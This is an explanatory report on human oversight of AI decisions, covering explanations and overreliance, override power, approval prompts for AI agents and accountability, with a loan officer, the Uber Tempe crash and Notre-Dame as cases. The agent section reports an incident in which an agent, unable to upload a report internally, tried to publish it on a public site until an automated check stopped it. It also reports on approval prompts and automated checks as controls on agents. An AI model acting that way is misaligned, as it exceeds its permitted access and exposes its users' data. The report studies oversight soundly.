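Explanations seemed to improve decisions in early experiments, but Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI 75%. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often raises their accuracy, even if they learn nothing about when it is wrong.

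Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good, and recruited 1,626 people online to judge beer reviews, book reviews or logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, while others also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw highlights of the words behind the recommendation were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either.

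The averages combined two opposite effects. Explanations tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, because they made people more likely to accept its recommendation either way. Book reviews were a partial exception, where explaining the AI's preferred answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on that task were obvious enough for participants to learn to rely on it less. They also tried arguing for the alternative answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

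More recent experiments mostly agree. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1 that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose, most likely because people agreed more often with an AI that was usually right.

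Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its technical details. People followed the AI more when the two verdicts agreed, while disagreement had little effect. Participants had no way of knowing that Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement was no sign of a right answer. Their reaction was understandable, since agreement between two sources is often a sign of a right answer in ordinary life, but it made them less likely to override errors.

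The fullest display made participants more reluctant to override than the plainest did, but hardly any better at knowing when to. Their false override rate fell from 32.2% to 22.6%, and their catch rate fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. By the signal-detection formulas in the previous section, their sensitivity, *d′*, rose only slightly, from about 0.31 to 0.38, while *c*, the measure of how much evidence they wanted before overriding, rose from about 0.31 to 0.56. Even with the fullest display, they were right only 66.9% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation.

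Explanations can be just as unhelpful to professionals. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans improved from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction. Adding a saliency map raised this to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In an experiment described in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% once people saw the AI's answer. After they read its explanation, accuracy was 48.8%, but their confidence had grown.

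### Making the check cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide, not always consciously, whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task themselves, many will accept the answer without checking. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only when it makes checking much easier.

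They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also showed its path, and when its answer was wrong, the path went through a wall. Highlighting the path reduced overreliance in large mazes, which are tedious to solve by hand, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" worked no better than no explanation, because people had to trace them step by step.

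When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw that version. People also relied on wrong answers less when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

These results revise the pessimistic reading of the earlier experiments, but explanations are unusually easy to check in a maze. Anyone can see that a path crosses a wall, and the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. In a loan file, an entry such as "Income over the past year: −14 points" is true, and it looks just as reasonable when the refusal is wrong as when it is right.

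The bank could still make checking easier by linking the explanation to the evidence. If the officer could click on the fall in income and open the page with the note about parental leave, he could check in a few seconds what might otherwise take a quarter of an hour. *AI, Take the Wheel* offers some support for this approach, finding that explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%.

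### Thinking before seeing the answer

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes efforts to help people understand an AI from efforts to make them consider the evidence for themselves. *Cognitive forcing* is an example of the second. The interface might make the officer wait before it shows the recommendation, show it only if he asks, or require him to record his own decision first.

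*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that designs like these reduced overreliance significantly more than explanations alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The designs also disproportionately helped people with a high *need for cognition*, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, and a bank can't count on every officer having that trait.

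Vasconcelos and colleagues report that forcing also made people less willing to follow the AI when it was right. Forcing may therefore make people quicker to override, the reverse of what explanations do, without making them much better at judging whether the AI is right. That would improve the decisions of officers who accept nearly everything and worsen those of officers who already override too often.

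Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. In a study by Spillner and colleagues, 300 people judged whether university students were likely to drop out, with a simulated AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Those who had to decide before seeing the AI's prediction accepted significantly more of its wrong answers than those who saw the prediction at once, and they took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes against 13.8.

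This is surprising, since one would expect people to defend a decision they had already made. Spillner and colleagues suggest that participants were more open to the AI's view because they had already put in the effort. The experiment included only four wrong predictions and its decisions affected no real students, so it doesn't show that loan officers would react the same way. By contrast, in a study that Spillner and colleagues cite, veterinary radiologists who judged first agreed less with the AI.

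Design details seem to matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports on 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. A design focused on the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most without adding to mental effort, but participants thought a design built around "what if" questions was more helpful. A bank that chose the design its officers preferred could therefore end up with one that reduces overreliance less.

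Time is a harder limit, because an officer with 60 files who needs 15 minutes to form his own view of each would take 15 hours to decide first on all of them. Spillner and colleagues suggest reserving the step for cases where the AI's confidence is low. In the earlier example, the step would then apply to 100 of the 1,000 files and cover 37 of the 100 errors, though probably not the courier's.

### Giving up accuracy for transparency

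The bank could buy a system simple enough for its officers to read instead of trying to explain a complex one. A short decision tree, for instance, is a series of yes-or-no questions, and the officer can follow the courier's application from one to the next. This explanation can't misrepresent the system because the officer is reading the same rules the system uses. But simpler models may miss patterns that complex ones find, and so make more mistakes.

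Hunsicker and colleagues asked 468 people to imagine choosing one of three AI systems for an organisation. The first was 75% accurate and fully transparent, the second was 85% accurate and partly transparent, and the third was 95% accurate and not transparent. Each participant chose for one setting: diagnosing an eye disease, screening job applicants, scoring credit, or selecting offenders for rehabilitation.

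Preferences were spread fairly evenly around the middle option. The odds of favouring accuracy were about 1.9 times as high in medicine as in credit scoring or hiring. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that people see medical errors as more serious and doubt that they would understand a medical explanation. However, all the experimental factors together, including the setting, explained only about 4% of the variation in choices. People inclined to trust technology leaned towards accuracy, and people who enjoy exploring how it works leaned towards transparency. Describing performance as an error rate did not significantly change which system people chose, but did lower their trust in it.

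The participants were members of the public making a hypothetical choice, so the study shows which system people prefer, not which would produce better decisions. If officers wrongly changed 3% of the transparent system's right outputs, the formula for accuracy after review implies that they would have to catch 89% of its errors to match the 95% accuracy of the opaque system used alone. If they caught half, accuracy would be about 85%. In the used-car experiment, people overrode fewer than half of the AI's errors under every display.

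The courier may value a true account of why the bank refused her even if the refusal stands, so accuracy isn't the only reason to want a readable system. Hunsicker and colleagues assumed that each step towards transparency lowers accuracy by ten percentage points, but they think the real trade-off depends on the field and the resources available. A bank could measure its own trade-off by testing a simple model and a complex one on the same past loans. If the simple model were only one point less accurate, officers who caught half its errors and wrongly changed 3% of its correct outputs would still need to do noticeably better with it than with the complex one to make up that point.

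## Control, or the power to override

*Control* is the power to change the outcome. Without it, an officer who understands exactly why the system refused the courier still can't help her. He has control over her application if she would have received a different answer had he judged the refusal wrong. Formal authority only permits him to change the answer, and organisations often grant it without making it usable.

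The advisers in Polish job centres had this kind of authority. Besides discouragement from managers, the EDPS lists heavy workloads, too little training and a lack of clear guidelines on when and how to override as obstacles to using it. Other reviewers have no such authority. In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, which left about 40% of students with lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

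The bank can check whether its officers have control by comparing their overrides with the decisions applicants finally received. If officers overrode 100 refusals last month and 70 of those applicants were still refused, something later in the process is undoing the officers' decisions. Overrides that officers wanted to make but didn't are harder to find, because the records don't show them.

### From one file to the whole system

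Anyone who intervenes needs time, a working mechanism, an alternative to the system's decision, and an employer who won't punish them for intervening. The practical requirements depend on the intervention's scope.

The smallest intervention is to *reject* one output. The loan officer declines to confirm the refusal, and the bank's software holds the letter. He needs enough time to read as far as the note about parental leave, and assurance that a default by this one borrower won't count against him. He also needs to be able to make a different decision, because if rejecting the output only sends the same data back through the same system, it will refuse the applicant again.

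He could instead *edit* the system's input. The system used £1,900 as her average monthly income, and if he entered her normal £2,400 and had it score her again, she would pass. Rescoring produces a new decision, but an edit takes longer than a rejection because he has to find evidence for the new figure. The software has to allow the change and keep the original figure, partly to protect him, since he may later have to show that he didn't invent the new one.

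If he isn't sure, he can *escalate* the case to someone with more knowledge or authority, such as a senior underwriter. This takes little of his time, but the underwriter has to have time for the case, and the bank has to decide what to tell the courier while she waits. If his manager marks him down for every case he escalates, he'll stop escalating them.

*Pausing* the system affects every applicant. An officer who has seen five refusals caused by parental leave in a month may suspect a fault, and a pause prevents more of them while someone investigates. He needs a switch he can use without waiting for a committee, and managers who will back him if he turns out to be wrong. The bank also needs another way to decide applications during the pause. A lender with 200,000 applications a year receives about 800 each working day, and at 15 minutes each, they would occupy 25 officers full time.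 If the lender has let those officers go, applicants will get no decisions during a pause, so its staff will be very reluctant to use the switch.

*Changing a threshold* alters every later decision. Lowering the bank's threshold from 80% to 70% would approve the courier, at 71%, along with everyone else between 70% and 80%, most of whom have no such note in their files. Choosing a new value requires months of repayment data, access to the system's settings and a trial on past loans, so it is a job for analysts and managers rather than an officer reviewing a single file. They must be able to report that the old threshold was wrong without being penalized for having chosen it.

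*Reversing a decision after an appeal* happens after the harm has begun. The courier has to learn of the refusal, complain, and reach a reviewer who has the records, the time to look at them afresh and the freedom to contradict a colleague. By then a reversal may be worth less to her. If the bank lends her the money in June, she has still lost the deliveries she would have made in April and May. If her appeal exposes a fault in how the system treats parental leave, correcting only her file leaves the fault in place for everyone who didn't complain.

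### How real control becomes nominal

An organisation can weaken any of these powers without formally withdrawing it, for example by changing a default. If the bank's refusals go out at five o'clock unless an officer objects, Baum and Laux's causal test places the officer on the loop rather than in it, and every file he doesn't reach becomes a refusal. Smaller design choices can also weaken his control, such as a bright "confirm" button with the override two menus away. The EDPS warns that even the colours on a display can lead an overseer to accept a decision hastily. The bank could reverse the default and hold unread refusals until the next day, though some applicants would then wait longer for an answer that doesn't change.

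A requirement to justify overrides is harder to judge. When a bank asks officers why they overrode a recommendation, their answers help it find faults in the system, and having to answer discourages overrides made on a whim. But if the bank asks for reasons only when officers disagree, agreeing becomes the easier choice.

The extra work of overriding a recommendation matters most when the officer also has a target to meet. Suppose he has to clear 60 files in an eight-hour day. Confirming a recommendation takes him 6 minutes, and overriding one takes 30, including the written reasons. Sixty confirmations would take six hours, and each override adds 24 minutes, so he has time for five overrides. If the system is wrong in 10% of files, he will get six errors on an average day. He can't correct them all even if he recognises each one at a glance, and he probably won't recognise them that quickly,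 because reading a file properly takes 15 minutes. Yet no rule forbids a sixth override, so the bank could truthfully tell a regulator that its officers may change any decision.

The bank could fix this by counting an override as five files towards the target, or by asking for written reasons on a random sample of confirmations too. Some overseers have far less time than this officer. According to the EDPS, social media content moderators have to judge within seconds whether material that an automated system has flagged is harmful.

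Fear of being wrong can deter people from overriding a system, just as a formal penalty can. The EDPS notes that people may not override an output because they worry about the consequences for themselves if the system later proves right. Removing these obstacles restores the officer's control but doesn't guarantee that he'll use it well.

### Control handed over too late

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and an operator whose job was to use them. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's data and video of the operator. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour at night, and the pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing.

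| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could be expected to see her |
| 1.5 | The system treats her as an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, with no alert |
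| About 1 | The operator looks up from her phone |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the car begins to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The system switched several times between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it switched, it discarded her previous positions, so it never correctly predicted that she would walk into the car's path. Uber's engineers had also not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

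Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently when there was no hazard. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but she got no signal that it had begun. When the alert sounded, the car was about 12 feet from the pedestrian and needed roughly two seconds of full braking to stop. Even then the system didn't brake hard, because Uber had designed it not to do so when braking could only make a collision less severe.

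The alert therefore gave the operator no control over whether the car hit the pedestrian. She could have had that control by watching the road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

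The operator in Tempe could have prevented the crash, but only by continuing to watch a car that almost always drove itself without trouble. The NTSB writes that people "are very poor at this task" and that they detect failures less well when failures are rare. The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds straight. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one, who also had to look away from the road occasionally to enter notes on a tablet. The cars had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

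The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking might have acted in time when a person couldn't, but Uber had switched them off during tests to avoid possible interference between radars. When a British research centre recreated the crash with a dummy, a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Uber later kept Volvo's system on, phased out the one-second suppression and put a second operator back in the car. It also installed a camera that alerts operators who look away for several seconds.

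The designer of a handover can compare the time between the signal and the harm with the time a person needs to notice, understand and act. A loan officer usually has hours. But if the bank's software sends him a doubtful case two minutes before it issues the refusal, he has almost as little chance to intervene as the operator in Tempe.

### Why people like to adjust an algorithm

Having some control also makes people more willing to use an algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict how 20 high school students had ranked on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentile points on average. Accurate predictions earned them up to $5.

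Only 32% of participants chose to use the model when they couldn't change its predictions, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points and 73% of those who could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions. In a second experiment, with 816 people, the size of the permitted adjustment made almost no difference. Of those who could adjust the predictions by up to 10 points, 71% chose the model, as did 71% when the limit was 5 points and 68% when it was 2. Among those who couldn't change the predictions at all, 47% chose it.

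People who could adjust the model's predictions also made more accurate predictions than those who had to use the model unchanged or not at all. They did better because more of them used the model, not because their adjustments improved its predictions. A third experiment, with 818 people, separated these effects by assigning everyone a method for the first ten predictions. Those who had to accept the model's predictions did significantly better than those who could change them freely, and about as well as those who could change them by up to 10 points. They were also less satisfied. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that participants often made the model's predictions worse.

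The experiments are good evidence that a little control makes people more willing to use an algorithm. Giving them that control improves decisions when they would otherwise ignore a model that predicts better than they do. At the bank, however, the system's recommendation already stands unless the officer changes it. If his adjustments were like those in the experiments, they would only make the bank's decisions less accurate.

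Unlike the participants, who saw the same nine facts as the model, the officer can also read the note about parental leave. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments may help when people have important information that the algorithm lacks. A tight limit would block those adjustments. The courier is nine points short of the bank's threshold, so an officer who could move her score by only two points could not get her to it.

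The results also suggest that people are poor judges of how much control they have, or at least don't mind having very little. In the third experiment, people who could move predictions by up to 10 points were about as satisfied as people who could change them without limit. A bank could keep its officers satisfied by letting them make adjustments too small to alter most outcomes, and the officers might well say in a staff survey that they felt in control.

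### Approving an agent's steps

AI agents raise the problem of control many times within a single task, because they read files, run commands and send messages, choosing each step based on the last. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it would take a person. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, METR estimated that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, could complete tasks of nearly five hours about half the time. That figure probably understates what current agents can do, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are progressing fast and that their progress is becoming harder to measure.

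A mistake early in such a task can spread. Passi and Singh (2026) studied the use of agents in a computational biology laboratory. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, they point out that agents work fast and across many systems, so a small error can cascade into altered data or deleted files.

The usual form of control is the *approval prompt*. The agent displays an action before taking it and continues only if the user agrees. For example, an agent asked to merge duplicate records in a customer database might ask to open a file, then to run a command that lists the duplicates, then to run another that compares addresses. If it asks 300 times and each careful check takes a minute, the user spends five hours checking.

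Most users won't read every request carefully, because nearly all requests are harmless and careful reading almost never turns up a problem. Judging a command properly also requires remembering the agent's goal, its plan and what it has already done, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that current interfaces do little to support this. The user is both the overseer and the person who wants the job finished. Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving oversight to somebody who doesn't benefit from the approval, but a person working alone with an agent has nobody else to ask.

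The AI developer Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of them. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and, partway through, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if people tire of reading prompts.

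The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers with something to lose. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, though not for what. Anthropic was also comparing them with an automated check it wanted to promote, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, 13.6% is a very low catch rate for commands meant to be obviously dangerous.

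Many users turn off permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Experienced users do this more often. According to The Decoder, which reports on an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions. *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the same study, puts the figure at over 40% for users with at least 750 sessions.

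Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to be moving from in the loop to on the loop, letting the agent run and stepping in when they see something wrong. That could be a sensible way to use limited attention, but it relies on users noticing trouble in time, as Uber relied on its operator. The figures don't measure how often users interrupted when they should have. They also don't prove that experience changes how people behave, since users who dislike giving an agent freedom may give up long before their 750th session.

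Careless approvals could affect later agents as well as the current task. Mitchell and colleagues worry that developers who treat approval as a sign of success will train those agents to produce whatever tired users approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

### Asking less often

One response is for the agent to ask for approval only when an action would be hard to undo. In the database example, the agent could read and compare records freely but would need approval to delete any. People are more likely to read prompts properly if they get three in an afternoon rather than 300. Somebody still has to decide which actions need approval. Anthropic leaves much of this decision to its automated check, which blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user.

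Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own setting, so some of the difference may come from who chose each one and what they were working on. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

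Users can also set limits in advance, such as giving the agent a copy of the database instead of the original, or letting it spend no more than £200. A strict version is a *sandbox*, an isolated space where the agent works without access to anything else. These limits work even when the user is tired. But the user has to foresee what the agent will need, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain, because each new capability needs its own configuration.

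A third option is to review the agent's plan before it starts. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. Some of those rejections must reflect a change of mind or a difference of taste, but they suggest that people read plans. A plan is written in ordinary language about the user's own goal, and it arrives before the user has seen 50 other requests.

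The agent's actions may still differ from its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to the agent's actions. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A plan to upload the report would have looked reasonable, and an automated check stopped the publication.

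The user can review a finished batch of the agent's work, with all the changes displayed together. This works well for code or a document, because the user can discard any changes that are wrong. Reviewing an email or a payment afterward is too late, so the user has to approve each one beforehand or deny the agent access to email and payments.

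## Accountability, or who answers for the decision

Suppose the loan officer confirms the refusal of the courier's loan application without reading as far as the note about parental leave. The courier complains, and the bank accepts that the refusal was a mistake, so somebody owes her an explanation.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a *forum*, the person or body the actor answers to. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An officer who records his reasons for a decision is not accountable in this sense if nobody reads them, or if his manager reads them but can't act on them.

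The forum the officer answers to affects what he looks for. If he answers only to the credit department, he will have to explain loans that went bad but almost never refusals. If he also answers to an ombudsman who hears applicants' complaints, he has a reason to look for mistakes that hurt applicants.

Answering for a decision is different from causing it. *Causal responsibility* means having helped cause the result. The officer contributed by clicking to release the refusal, but so did the developers who gave the system no way to use the note and the manager who set a target of 60 files a day. *Moral responsibility* means that blame would be fair. According to Sterz and colleagues, it requires the power to change the result, enough knowledge to see the need, and self-control. An officer who had six minutes and never reached the note has a decent excuse, but one who read the note and ignored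 it has none. *Legal liability* means that the law can make someone pay or punish them. A claim over a mistaken refusal would normally be against the bank, even if the officer was careless.

The officer can therefore owe an explanation for a mistake that wasn't his fault. If he explains that he had six minutes for the file, the bank may change the target. He can also deserve blame and never have to explain himself, because nobody checks the recommendations he confirms.

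### When nobody meets the conditions for blame

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that machines that learn break the usual link between a machine and the people responsible for it. We normally hold the manufacturer or operator responsible for what a machine does because we assume they can predict and control it. But a learning system takes its rules from data, and in principle neither of them can predict how it will behave. Blaming them would therefore be unfair, and blaming the machine would make no sense. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a *responsibility gap*.

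The software company could have predicted that a system trained on income records would misread some interruptions in income, and it could have tested for that, even though nobody there wrote a rule against parental leave or could have predicted the courier's refusal in particular. Failing to test for a foreseeable kind of error is ordinary negligence. This objection narrows Matthias's gap to harms that careful testing would have missed.

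Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the problem into four gaps. In a *culpability gap*, nobody deserves blame for the harm. In a *moral accountability gap*, the people involved can't explain the decision to those it affects, and in a *public accountability gap*, officials can't explain it to the public. In an *active responsibility gap*, the people who build and use the system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or can't fulfil it. Only the culpability gap is about blame, so a bank that keeps good records can give the courier the reasons for the refusal even if nobody was at fault.

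### When the nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite failure, which she called a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person, usually whoever was closest when the system failed, takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology and the company behind it.

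In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime over its test car's fatal 2018 crash in Tempe. In 2020, a grand jury indicted the car's operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues object in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) that she bore all the criminal liability, although Uber's technology and safety culture had contributed to the death. Uber settled with members of the victim's family, so no civil trial examined its role.

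The case only partly fits Elish's description. The operator was watching a television show, and an attentive driver could have prevented the crash, so some of the blame was fair. But she did not choose to put one operator in each car instead of two, or to suppress emergency braking for a second without an alert. The people who made those choices should still be questioned, despite her guilt.

### Meaningful human control

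Debates about autonomous weapons popularised the phrase *meaningful human control*, and the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a precise account in 2018. Their first condition, *tracking*, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts of the situation. The second, *tracing*, requires that the outcome can be traced to at least one person who designs or uses the system, understands what it can do, and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

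The bank's reason for refusing people is that they are unlikely to repay. If the system refuses the courier because she took parental leave, it isn't tracking that reason. If the officer knows only that low scores mean refusal, and the developers never learned how the bank uses the scores, tracing fails too. Adding an override button would fix neither problem. A system could also meet both conditions without anyone intervening in a particular decision.

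In Tempe, the car's software didn't respond properly to a person crossing away from a crosswalk, which is a failure of tracking. The engineers knew about the suppressed braking, but the operator got no signal when the suppression began. Tracing therefore means looking at the people who designed her job as well as at her.

The account is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. The bank wants to avoid losses, and the courier wants someone to consider her circumstances. A system could track the bank's reason perfectly while ignoring the courier's. Someone has to decide whose reasons are relevant, and the two conditions do not settle that.

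### How much the overseer's answer can change

Chiodo and colleagues classify oversight arrangements using computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a machine can solve. In a *reduction*, a machine solves one problem by consulting a solver for another problem at certain points. That solver is called an *oracle*. In human oversight, the AI system is the machine and the overseer is the oracle.

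The classification depends on *real queries*, which are points where the overseer's answer can change the final output. Stopping the system doesn't count, because a stopped system produces no output.

| Set-up | What the loan officer can do | In computability theory | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Release the refusal or stop it | The system computes a *total function*, reaching its answer without him | Fatigue, automation bias, lack of courage to stop it |
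| Endpoint action | Read the score and make the decision | A *many-one reduction*, with one real query whose answer is the output | Confusing or incomplete displays, late notice, no second check |
| Involved interaction | Answer questions that depend on his earlier answers | A *Turing reduction*, with no fixed limit on real queries | Unclear roles, accumulated bias, many exchanges that change little |

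In an involved interaction, the system might ask the officer whether four months of low income reflect the courier's usual earnings. After he answers, it would rescore her application and ask about something else. Chiodo and colleagues favour this set-up when the stakes are high, because the officer can use his own knowledge and notice problems before the system reaches a result.

An officer who must approve every refusal before it goes out is in the loop under Baum and Laux's causal test. But if he can only approve or block the refusal, he is still doing trivial monitoring.

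The mathematics also leaves out human limits. A fixed list of 20 yes-or-no questions is computationally equivalent to one choice among more than a million possible sets of answers, but a person who can answer 20 questions can't sensibly choose from a million options. Chiodo and colleagues accept that people don't behave like abstract oracles. They also point out that showing that a process includes a person is easy, while showing how much that person does is much harder. A bank, for example, could ask its officer for a judgement and then ignore it.

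Chiodo and colleagues sort the causes of failure into five groups: the AI, the workflow, the interface, the overseer, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. One of their examples is the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris, where an ordinary alarm sent the monitoring office a message that didn't specify where the fire was. The employee on duty was on his third day in the job and had no supervisor with him. He had to send a guard up to the attic, a six-minute climb, and the guard went to the wrong building. The employee then called his manager, who didn't answer. More than half an hour passed between the first alarm and the call to the fire brigade.

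Most of the fault lay in the workflow, the interface and the rules, rather than with the two confused employees. French fire alarms don't call the brigade automatically, and the cathedral's procedure depended on someone inexperienced getting everything right.

### Dividing responsibility

More involvement gives an overseer more power to prevent harm but makes responsibility harder to assign. In an endpoint action, investigators can look at two human choices, the choice to use the AI and the choice to accept its output. In an involved interaction, each answer affects the next question, and each question can affect how the officer sees the case. Chiodo and colleagues call the resulting trade-off between responsibility and explainability unavoidable and doubt that interaction logs would always resolve it.

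"Unavoidable" seems too strong for a system like the bank's. If the bank has kept the exact version it used, it can change one of the officer's answers and rerun the system to see whether that answer mattered, at least until the altered run produces a question the officer never saw. The problem is more serious with a less repeatable system or a long conversation.

When no one can establish who caused a harm, courts can sometimes divide liability by risk. Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from English asbestos cases in which workers developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after exposure at several employers, and doctors couldn't determine whose asbestos had caused it. In 2006, the House of Lords held employers liable in proportion to the risk each had created, so one that accounted for 30% of the exposure would pay 30% of the damages. Parliament soon changed the rule for mesothelioma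 so that victims could recover full damages from one employer, but the reasoning is still relevant. A court would have trouble setting the shares, though, because the risk created by a confusing screen or a target of 60 files is harder to measure than years of exposure.

Whatever the set-up, Chiodo and colleagues are wary of holding the overseer solely liable unless the person acted maliciously or with serious negligence. Even then, they argue, designers should have built in checks on what one overseer could do. They describe a two-way deferral in which the overseer trusts the AI while its designers trust the overseer to catch its mistakes. Punishing only the overseer does not address the designers' reliance on the overseer.

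### Whether accountability makes people check

Accountability might also prevent mistakes, if people who expect to explain themselves check more carefully. Much of the evidence comes from simulated flying. In *Automation*, Skitka reports an experiment in which 80 students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that alerted them when something needed a response. The aid missed six of 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that their gauges were always right.

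Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to mention, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same events. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. They had also underestimated its reliability, guessing about 81% when the true figure was 94%, so excessive trust in the aid can't fully explain these errors.

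Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces these errors. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer unannounced events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Both kinds of accountability gave them a reason to check the aid against the gauges.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found, however, that imposing accountability on professional pilots in a flight simulator had no significant effect. Pilots may already feel so accountable that an experimenter's instruction adds little. The pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation made fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), from the same line of research, reports that students and pilots who felt this way checked the automation more. Feeling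 accountable may make people more careful, or people who are already careful may be more likely to feel accountable.

Later tests also disagree. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, except among students whom the researchers held accountable.

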